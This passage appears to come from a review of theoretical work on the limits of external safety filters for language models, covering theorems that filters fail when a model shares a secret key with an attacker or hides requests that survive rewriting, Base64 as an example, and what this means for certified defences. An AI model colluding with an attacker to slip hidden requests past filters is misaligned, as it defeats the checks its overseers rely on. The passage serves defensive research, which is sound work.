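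They prove that even filters with far more computing time fail if the model cooperates more closely with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Another of their theorems, relevant to the repair step in smoothing, covers filters that rewrite the prompt. Such a filter fails if the hidden message can survive the permitted edits, as a robust watermark would.

They also prove that for every model there is a second model whose answers are harmful, under a specially constructed definition of harm, but no efficient filter that checks answers can tell them apart from the first model's.

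Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, and that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no efficient filter of this kind works for every possible model. They also have little bearing on ordinary persona prompts, which usually state the request openly. The closest real example in this area is probably Base64, which GPT-4 could follow and GPT-3.5 could not.

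The theorem about prompts doesn't affect VALID's certificate, because the certificate's proof makes no assumptions about the main model. If the main model decrypts a hidden request and answers it in plain words, the guide model assigns that answer the same low probability as before. The theorem about answers is more of a problem, because VALID would accept harmful content disguised as typical on-topic text. Erase-and-check also keeps its guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover a request that appears nowhere in the prompt.

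When a certificate covers a distribution of prompts, average risk can be far lower than worst-case risk, and the constructed model is an extreme case. A developer could sample a million harmless prompts, see no harmful answers and correctly report an upper bound of about three in a million on their rate, while an attacker who hides requests in puzzles could succeed every time.

Neither set of results rules out defences that read a model's internal activations, such as Lu and colleagues' activation capping. Glukhov and colleagues expect it would be hard to guarantee that such methods work reliably.
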